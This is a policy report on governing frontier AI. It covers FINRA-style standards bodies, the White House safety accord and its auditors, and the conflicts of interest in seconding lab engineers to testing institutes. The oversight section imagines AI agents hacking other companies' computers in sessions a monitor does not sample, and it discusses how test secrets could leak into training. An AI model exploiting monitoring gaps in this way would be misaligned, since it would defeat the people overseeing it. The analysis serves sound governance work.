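Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. This would give the body a power that most AI safety institutes lack. But Hassabis set no date and did not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a clear plan for making it mandatory. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

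The early tests could make that decision harder. Hassabis would have the body consult the developers on these tests, and later write secret tests of its own. This order is sensible because the developers know the most about their models. However, the body would be using the results of tests that the developers had helped write to judge whether its system worked. It could avoid this by including some secret tests from the start, perhaps borrowed from a government institute.

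### What Amodei and Altman want instead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modelled on the FAA, that could block model releases from the day it is set up. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that all three men want outsiders to test frontier models before public release and disagree mainly about whether government should have the final decision.

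Amodei's agency would depend least on developers' goodwill, since it could refuse to approve a model it had not been able to test properly. It would still need experts, and it could come under the same political control as the US testing centre. Altman's forum could put pressure on companies outside the United States, but governments would first have to agree to it, and they might not trust a forum led by the country where most leading developers are based.

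In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a stronger federal testing centre and for a federal law that would adopt recent state rules on AI and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). By September it was working on a private standards body. A country could have both a public testing centre and a private standards body, but the private body might give Congress a reason to put off paying for the public one.

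The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a public regulator to set the standards after hearing from industry, government specialists and independent researchers. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that standards never fall below a level already set. Hassabis's proposal has no such rule, so his standards body could use its regular updates to make a test easier as well as harder, and outsiders might struggle to tell which it had done.

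### How the plan lost its government overseer

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would oversee the body. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposed regulating technology, saw merit in Hassabis's idea and preferred it to direct government regulation.

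The SEC has long supervised FINRA, so it could probably tell whether an AI body was following its own procedures and treating companies equally. It would be much less able to judge whether a test for biological weapons risk was any good. The federal testing centre could check that, but would need far more staff.

The plan for federal oversight stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without the government. They had tentatively named their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) said it would set standards for testing models before release,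 reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports did not explain how it would enforce these standards. There was no news of a launch by early December.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the idea and accused the biggest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with those labs, but his concern is reasonable. If three companies write the standards, they could choose tests that suit their own models or require paperwork that only a large company can afford. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would help smaller firms only until their models were good enough to compete with the leaders.

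### Why brokers can't leave FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It writes rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes.

FINRA's independence from any one member depends heavily on federal law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, so a broker that objects to a fine cannot leave and carry on as before. The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. The Standards Authority would have neither compulsory membership nor this kind of government oversight. A developer could leave after a bad result and keep selling its models, though it might lose some customers.

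FINRA also has thousands of member firms. If the three founders of the Standards Authority split its costs equally, each would provide a third of its income. Washington Mutual provided less than half that share of its supervisor's income.

FINRA's rules require governors who represent the public to outnumber those from industry. This prevents industry governors from outvoting the others, but only if the public governors remain independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift", in which a board's priorities gradually shift because its public representatives' conflicts of interest change.

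In November 2026 FINRA asked to change the rule requiring a public majority on its board. The SEC, the public agency that oversees FINRA, has to consider such a request. The founders of an AI standards body with no government overseer could promise an independent majority at launch and remove it later without asking anyone. A law could prevent this by fixing the balance of the board and defining who counts as independent. The definition should exclude people who hold shares in a frontier developer or have recently worked for one.

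### Is FINRA strict enough?

Critics have long accused FINRA of being too lenient with its members. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised it for favouring brokerage firms over the investors it is supposed to protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules.

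FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which would warn investors about them. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, and identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG based its list on public records of customer complaints, regulatory problems and links to firms that FINRA had expelled. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, who may benefit from evidence that a regulator missed misconduct. FINRA may also have known something about the 13 firms that the public records did not show, or it may have been slow to use a new power. Still, if SLCG was right about even a few of the firms, FINRA failed to give investors a warning they should have had.

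None of this evidence compares FINRA with a taxpayer-funded regulator such as the SEC, which has its own problem with accountants' ties to former employers. The criticisms therefore show that a self-regulatory organisation can be lenient, but not that industry money caused the leniency. The whistleblowers' allegation is the most worrying for AI because it concerns FINRA's largest members, and nearly all frontier developers are large.

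Bennett's point about fines would also apply to AI. Suppose a developer has yearly sales of $40 billion and expects a new model to raise them by 10%, or about $333 million a month. If a 30-day review would delay the release by a month, a $10 million fine for skipping it would equal only 3% of the extra sales from that month. The fine would have to be more than 33 times as large to remove the incentive. A rule that keeps a model off the market until it passes review would work better than fines of the size regulators usually impose, but a private body could not enforce it without legal backing.

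### The case for industry money

Developers can provide money much faster than Congress can, and Hassabis wanted his body to be working within months.

The developers could also provide far more money. A hypothetical standards body that employed 150 testers at an average cost of $800,000 each and spent $180 million on computing would have a yearly budget of $300 million. That is 30 times the budget of the US testing centre, but it would cost three founding companies only $100 million each.

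Salaries that high would also make testers less tempted by a later job at a lab, though the benefit would be smaller if they thought their pay depended on the companies continuing to approve of the body.

Industry funding may also be more politically feasible. Kahn expects the Trump administration to like an arrangement in which the labs pay instead of taxpayers and the system is voluntary at first. Even a weaker body could find problems if it opens next year, whereas Congress might never create a better one. The stalled executive order weakens this argument, though, because industry funding was not enough to win the administration's agreement.

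All of these advantages come from a large and reliable budget. A levy set by law could provide the same amount without letting developers decide each year whether to pay, but it would take longer to introduce. Until then, the founders could put several years' money into an irrevocable trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Five years at $300 million a year would take $1.5 billion, and the pressure would return as the trust ran out.

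### Who should pay for writing the standards?

Joint funding can protect testers from any one developer, but it may still give developers as a group too much influence. If all the founding companies dislike a proposed test, none of the body's funders has a reason to defend it. This influence is hard to detect because the body can still be strict about tests that the whole industry accepts.

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a way to reduce this influence. It was written by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency; Elham Tabassi, a former AI adviser at NIST; and Kat Duffy, a specialist in digital policy. Under their proposal, defining safety standards, building test equipment and evaluating models would be organised and funded separately. AI companies could not fund decisions about what counts as "safe" or "tested", but they could pay for shared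 testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons.

The separation would be fairly cheap. Employing 20 specialists to write the standards, at $300,000 each, would cost $6 million a year, or 2% of the $300 million budget in the earlier example. A government or a group of foundations could afford that, and industry could still pay for the expensive computing. Whoever funds the standards writers, they should publish where their money came from.

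Completely separating standards from tools would be difficult. A standard might forbid a model from giving "meaningful help" to someone making a biological weapon. Engineers would then have to decide which tasks to test, how many attempts to allow and what score counts as meaningful help. If companies paid for those decisions, they would regain some of the influence that the separation was meant to remove. The people who write the standards should therefore set the pass mark and be able to reject a tool that does not measure what they intended.

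Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubt that other countries would accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. They expect the public to distrust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Neutral funding would reduce this distrust only if the people writing the standards were also free to choose subjects that developers would rather avoid.

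Funding rules would not guarantee access to the models either. As the three experts point out, companies now grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. They also warn that a body with early access to every lab's models would be a major target for spies. Governments would probably want to classify some of its findings.

### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September, while three developers were planning their standards body, President Trump signed a separate accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The article also notes that the companies were already doing some of what the accord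 asks, or had promised to.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to. The company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixed any problems.

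Each company chooses its own auditor. The wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* asks it to "partner with" an auditor, and none of the four layers provides for anyone else to approve the choice. Two days before the signing, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reported that the labs were selecting their own outside evaluators.

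The auditor reports to the board committee, not to the government or the public. This is better than reporting only to the managers whose work is under review. Directors have good reason to want to know about a flaw that could lead to a disaster or a lawsuit, and they can order managers to fix it. They have much less reason to tell anyone outside the company, especially just before an important release.

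The auditor also only has to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company designs a system to check 2% of its AI agents' sessions for attempted hacking. If the system checks 2%, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, even if agents are attacking other companies' computers in some of the other 98%. A conscientious auditor might point this out, but the company could choose one that would answer only the question it was asked.

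The accord originally had no deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several on 3 December, but it still describes the accord as non-binding. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He previously chaired the SEC, so he knows the FINRA model well.

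By 31 December each company is supposed to have hired its auditor, formed its internal safety team and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors will check. Stan points out that there is no deadline for completing an audit, so the committees may hold their first meetings with no audit to discuss.

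Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline and that the "critical areas" the controls should cover remain undefined. The companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, Faisal adds. An auditor worried about one company would need a way to contact the task force without going through that company or its industry group.

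### Hired or assigned?

The proposals would give developers very different amounts of control over their testers.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Government role | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | A task force tracks voluntary deadlines | None |
| Standards Authority, as reported | Not stated | None | None stated |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body runs the tests | Federal oversight | Yes, once the tests become mandatory |
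| Amodei's federal agency | The agency | Runs the system | Yes, from the start |

An auditor hired under the accord depends on the developer for next year's contract. Factories in Gujarat bought false pollution reports under the same arrangement. Auditors there became more honest when someone other than the factories assigned them, set their fees and repeated their work, but the accord includes none of these changes.

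Certification by the Standards Authority would exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient certified one. If one of the ten certified auditors was lenient and developers knew which, all six companies could hire it. Assigning auditors at random would give each company a 10% chance of getting it. The authority could make the assignments, since it would already have the list of certified auditors.

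Letting an authority control the list of auditors would move some of the pressure from the auditors to the authority. A developer that paid a third of the authority's budget might object to an auditor who had been hard on it before, and the authority could quietly leave that auditor off the list. The authority would need a public majority on its board and money that the founders could not withdraw. It would also have to give auditors it removed a reason and a chance to appeal to someone outside the industry.

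The six companies could improve the accord without waiting for a new organisation. Their independent board committees could hire and dismiss the auditors, as American law requires for the financial auditors of listed companies. Managers would then find it harder to replace an auditor they disliked. Each company could also give its auditor a fixed three-year contract, publish the fee and the questions it asked, and let the auditor send the full report to the board and the federal testing centre at the same time. The last change would matter most to outsiders, because officials could compare auditors' findings across the companies.

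A government could also license several private standards bodies and let developers choose between them. Competition might keep costs down and encourage the bodies to invent better tests. But developers might pick the most lenient body, a risk that also arose when American banks could choose their supervisor. To prevent this, the government would have to repeat some of each body's tests and withdraw the licence of any body that regularly missed serious problems. It would still need its own skilled testers, though fewer than if it tested every model itself.

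## Secondments: staff lent to governments by companies and universities

A government that lets private auditors check AI developers still needs its own testers, and the quickest way to get skilled ones is to borrow them. In a secondment, a person works for one organisation for a limited time while keeping a job, or a right to return to one, at another. Some engineers who would never give up a lab career for a civil service salary might accept one for a year. But they would be testing AI models while still employed by a company that sells such models.

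### A tester who still has another employer

An engineer seconded from an AI lab to a safety institute knows they will return to the lab when the posting ends, and often knows who will decide their next promotion. If the lab still pays their salary, it can also cut the posting short. An engineer who resigns to join the institute may still have friends at the lab and may hope to go back, but the lab no longer pays them and might not rehire them.

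For many engineers, shares matter more than salary. Technology companies often award shares that vest, meaning that employees receive them in instalments over several years. Employees who resign normally lose their unvested shares, while those on leave may keep receiving theirs. Suppose an engineer has been awarded 3,600 shares over three years, worth $200 each, and starts a one-year government posting after the first year. The remaining 2,400 shares are worth $480,000, and half of them will vest during the posting. A test result that lowered the share price by 10% would cost this engineer $48,000, but would cost nothing to a colleague who had resigned and sold every share.

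Section 208, the US criminal law on federal employees' financial conflicts, covers the interests of an outside employer as well as the employee's own. An engineer who joins the government on leave from a lab therefore has to stay out of matters involving that lab for the whole posting. If the engineer has instead resigned and sold all their shares, the main limit is the one-year ethics rule on former employers.

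### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, announced the Tech Force in December 2025. Most members are early-career engineers whom agencies hire for up to two years, and they have no other employer. But the programme also borrows experienced managers from technology companies to lead them.

About thirty companies signed up at first, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google's public-sector business, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. Nine more joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 37, MeriTalk reported. OPM says the partners provide training, nominate their own employees, and help Tech Force members who want private-sector jobs afterwards. The young engineers can therefore see which companies might hire them next, even though none employs them yet.

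Managers lent to the US Tech Force take unpaid leave from their companies and become full-time government employees on government pay. They can keep their shares and return to their old jobs afterwards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

Letting the managers' shares keep vesting raised a legal problem, because section 209 of the criminal code bans outside pay for government work. OPM asked the Justice Department for advice, and the department's Office of Legal Counsel replied in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). The office considered a hypothetical employee whose company had awarded the shares in December 2024, before anyone discussed a government posting. The shares would vest as long as the person remained an employee, including while on leave for any reason. The office concluded that such shares generally reward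 past work for the company, not the government job.

The lawyers' advice came with conditions. A company should make any discretionary award of shares before it decides whom to nominate. It could break the law by making new awards during the posting, or by giving the employee better health insurance than it gives people on other kinds of work-related leave. The lawyers also assumed that the employee would stay out of every matter affecting the company and work on technology projects, not policy.

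This reasoning fits an AI testing centre badly. The Office of Legal Counsel considered a hypothetical company that was large, publicly traded and active in many kinds of business, and said it had not considered shares awarded by start-ups. It also treated close dealings between the company and the agency as a warning sign. A testing centre deals with only a handful of developers, each with a strong interest in its results. The office suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency might choose not to lend it staff, though the law would not require this. AI developers that followed this suggestion could lend engineers to most agencies, but not to the one that tests their models.

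### Slow hiring and doubts about loyalty

Recruitment has been slower than OPM hoped. By late May 2026 agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started work. The first manager on loan from industry was due to start at OPM the following week, and more than 15 others were waiting for a suitable post. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) adds that the director could not name the first manager's company. By 17 November about 500 engineers were at work, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That figure does not separate borrowed managers from other recruits.

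OPM had planned to recruit more than 100 managers from companies, and ethics specialists objected to the terms. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), the lawyer Michael Fallings asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government had recently pushed out technologists and was now replacing them with people who might owe something to a company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" there.

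Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said at the launch that the agency had looked into the conflicts of interest and did not expect them to stop people from joining. He later told Fortune (2026) that safeguards would include keeping people from industry out of procurement decisions. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) argued that almost anyone worth recruiting from industry would have unvested shares, and that asking them to give these up would be unworkable.

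Kupor is probably right about recruitment, but his explanation of why the shares are not payment for government work does not answer Painter's worry that the work could change what the shares are worth. Recusal can deal with that worry if a manager from a cloud computing company is replacing an old housing database and someone else chooses the supplier. Recusal is much harder if the job is to decide how dangerous AI models are.

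There is no public sign so far that any Tech Force member tests frontier models. LawAI found that the programme's listed projects included building applications and modernising data, but not AI evaluation. LawAI thinks evaluation would suit the programme and might attract better applicants. If OPM agrees, it should first write separate rules for testers.

Earlier American exchanges with companies were stricter in some ways. The Department of Homeland Security barred borrowed executives from management, procurement and any other work that would benefit their employers, and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. The Defense Department's exchanges barred company staff from seeing non-public information with commercial value, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Ethics Guardrails for Talent Exchanges* (2021). That rule would make it almost impossible for an institute to borrow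 an AI tester from a developer, because the institute's secret tests and its results for rival models are that kind of information.

### Universities, charities and guest researchers

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, tribal governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profit organisations. A posting can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more, and the agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. The act excludes ordinary companies, so an AI developer could not lend an engineer, but a qualifying charity could, even if much of its money came from people who owned shares in a developer.

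Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, worked full-time at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he joked that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford was lending him. He did not name the law that allowed this, but his description of universities and foundations paying for federal employees fits the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.

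Reich's university pay included no unvested shares in an AI developer, and Stanford does not sell frontier models. But his posting shows a practical weakness of borrowing academics, which is that they may not stay long. He was on sabbatical, and although he seriously considered staying, he left partly because he wanted to finish other projects before returning to teach. He also says he is not deeply skilled in technical safety research. His work included helping to launch an international network of institutes, which required different skills from breaking a model's safeguards.

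The American testing centre can also take guest researchers, an option it listed in December 2025, when it was called CAISI, alongside federal hiring and joint work with non-profits. Guest researchers at its parent agency, NIST, generally stay on their home employer's payroll and do not become federal employees, so the criminal conflict-of-interest laws for employees do not automatically apply to them. The centre therefore has to write its own limits into each agreement. Guest status would be a poor way to bring in someone who would see unreleased models, though it suits a statistician who wants to improve the scoring of published tests.

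British departments can take people on secondment for up to two years without an open competition. The home employer usually keeps paying the secondee, and the department can reimburse the employer. Secondees have to follow the Civil Service Code and declare conflicts of interest. But Britain's rules on jobs after government have exempted secondees who return to their home organisation and stay there for two years. This makes sense for a hospital manager, who could hardly accept a posting without being free to go home, but it also exempts an engineer's return to an AI lab, which is the move that matters most. The EU's national experts on loan have a similar right to return, but usually to a government rather than a company.

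### Accountants and tax advisers who went back

The SEC has borrowed expertise in this way since the 1970s. Its chief accountant's office takes on mid-career accountants, mostly from large audit firms, as fellows for about two years. They help develop rules, answer companies' questions about difficult accounting and work with the bodies that set accounting standards. Many then return to their firms, often as partners. The SEC pays the fellows, so their old firms cannot threaten their salaries, but a fellow who expects to go back has reason to care what the firm thinks of their work.

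The most relevant evidence on bias comes from Kubic and colleagues, who found that SEC accountants' ties to their old firms affected their reviews for several years. Those accountants were not fellows, and reviewing one company's accounts differs from writing guidance for all companies. But if fellows are biased in the same way, they leave before the bias fades, and so would an AI engineer on a one-year loan.

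The fellowship can also help the SEC avoid accounting rules that nobody can apply, because fellows who have just come from auditing companies will quickly notice such problems. The SEC gets the most from that knowledge, at the least risk, when fellows explain how audits work and permanent staff decide what the rule should be.

An adviser who still works for a company may leak government secrets that the company can profit from, as happened with the accounting firm PwC in Australia. Peter Collins, a PwC tax partner, advised the Treasury on new laws to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. He had signed confidentiality agreements but passed details of the plans to colleagues. PwC used the information to sell companies ways around a law that took effect in January 2016.

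Australia's tax office noticed in 2016 that some companies were quickly reorganising to escape the law, but the regulator of tax advisers did not ban Collins until late 2022. After a Senate committee published internal PwC emails in May 2023, the head of PwC Australia stepped down. The firm then sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

Collins was an outside adviser, not a secondee, so he could keep serving PwC's clients while he helped the Treasury. A full-time posting is safer in that respect. But secondees return to an employer that could use what they know, and a personal promise of secrecy may achieve little when colleagues want the information too, as Collins's case and KPMG's use of leaked inspection lists both show. The employer should therefore also sign the secrecy agreement and face a penalty if it uses the information. The Department of Defense (2021)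 already required a written agreement between the agency, the company and the participant for its exchanges.

### A developer's engineer at a testing institute

Suppose a developer lends an engineer to an AI safety institute for a year to design tests of whether models can carry out cyber-attacks. The engineer has 2,400 unvested shares, as in the earlier example, and will return to the developer afterwards.

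Some tasks carry little risk. The engineer could build the software that runs tests and records results, improve the statistical analysis, teach permanent staff how to draw out a model's full abilities, and try out new tests on old models that are no longer sold. Colleagues can check all of this work, and most of it remains useful after the engineer leaves.

The engineer should not test the home company's models, edit reports about them, negotiate access to them or manage the people who do this work. Under guidance from the Department of Commerce (2026), NIST's parent department, employees who direct a subordinate's work on a matter are personally taking part in it. The engineer should also stay away from competitors' unreleased models, because of the shares and because the engineer would learn things that the home company would want to know.

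Designing the tests is harder to classify. An engineer who knows that their employer's model is vulnerable to one kind of attack might leave that attack out of the tests, perhaps without meaning to. A pass mark affects every developer even if none is named, and when there are only five or six developers, American government lawyers might decide that section 208 applies. The engineer could propose tests and explain what each one measures, while permanent staff choose which to use and where to set the pass mark.

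The institute needs to make clear, before the posting starts, what the engineer may take back to the home company. The engineer and the company can fairly benefit from general skills, published methods and a better understanding of government, but not from secret test questions, plans for future tests or results for competitors' models. If the engineer discovers a new way around safeguards that affects several developers, the institute should tell all of them at the same time, so that the home company does not hear first.

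A seconded engineer will still know the institute's secret test tasks after leaving, so the institute should limit how many they see. Suppose the institute has 200 secret tasks, and an engineer with unrestricted access writes 40 and reads 60 more. The institute then has to replace 100 tasks when the engineer leaves. At two working days each, that takes 200 working days, nearly a year of one person's work, which cancels much of the benefit of the secondment. If the engineer sees only the 40 tasks they wrote, replacing them takes 80 working days.

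| Risk | Rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops the engineer's pay | The government pays the whole salary | The company decides pay and promotion after the posting |
| The engineer worries about the share price | The engineer sells vested shares and the company pauses the rest | Paused shares still rise and fall in value |
| The engineer favours the company or harms a competitor | No work on either's models, and permanent staff set pass marks | The engineer's tests may reflect the company's view of the risks |
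| The company trains its models on secret tests | The engineer sees few tests, the institute replaces them, and the company agrees not to use them | Outsiders would find misuse hard to prove |

Pausing the vesting of an engineer's shares stops the engineer from collecting them during the posting, but the shares are still worth more if the company does well. Selling them would solve the problem, but the engineer cannot sell shares that have not yet vested. The company could instead replace them with a fixed sum of money, set before the posting begins, so that no test result could change what the engineer was owed. In the United States, government lawyers would have to approve this first, because the Office of Legal Counsel considered only shares that kept vesting on their original terms.

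None of these rules removes the engineer's interest in pleasing a future boss. The company could promise in writing that the engineer will return to a job at the same grade, with a pay rise that matches the average for similar staff. This would make it harder to punish the engineer openly, though the company could still do so in less visible ways, such as assigning duller projects. The company could also keep the engineer away from the team that prepares models for the institute's tests until the institute has replaced the tasks the engineer saw.

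With all these limits, a secondee from a developer can still be useful for building tools and teaching staff, but can't help test the model they know best. The institute can get that knowledge without a secondment by questioning the developer's engineers. They would answer as the developer's employees, so the testers would know whose interests they represent.

### Academics, better pay and home-grown testers

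Academics are an alternative to company staff, since a computer scientist on leave from a university usually doesn't work for a seller of frontier models. But many academics consult for AI companies, own shares in start-ups or depend on company research grants. They may also have less experience with the newest models than company staff do. An institute should ask them the same questions about money and future jobs as it asks engineers from industry, and should pay their salaries itself if it can. Free secondments appeal to a poorly funded centre such as the American one, but they let the university decide when the work ends.

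AI safety institutes would need fewer secondees if they paid permanent staff more, as Britain could afford to do at AISI. Recruiting lab employees this way would create less of a conflict of interest than seconding them, because they would not be promised a job back at the lab.

Training the institute's own people takes longer than borrowing secondees, but the institute keeps more of the benefit. LawAI reports that security clearance for an average new federal employee takes two to six months or more. If a secondee on a one-year posting gets clearance four months after starting, and loses access to new secret tests for the last two months, they have only six months for sensitive work. A permanent employee who trains for a year and then stays for three more can do sensitive work for 36 months.

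Governments have struggled to keep trained people, partly because temporary staff often have to compete for permanent jobs. LawAI suggests letting Tech Force members who complete the programme move into federal jobs without competing against the public. A bill introduced in the House in November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent posts (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Such a law would help a testing institute more than another round of short postings would, if the institute had the budget to employ the fellows.

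LawAI also suggests sending government staff to work in companies for one or two years. They would learn how developers build and test models, gaining skills that no course could teach, but they would also make friends at the company and perhaps get a job offer. To limit this conflict of interest, an institute could bar returning staff from testing the host company's models for a few years, or send them to a university or a non-profit evaluator instead. Staff sent to a university or non-profit would see less of how a frontier lab works, but they could test any developer's models as soon as they returned.
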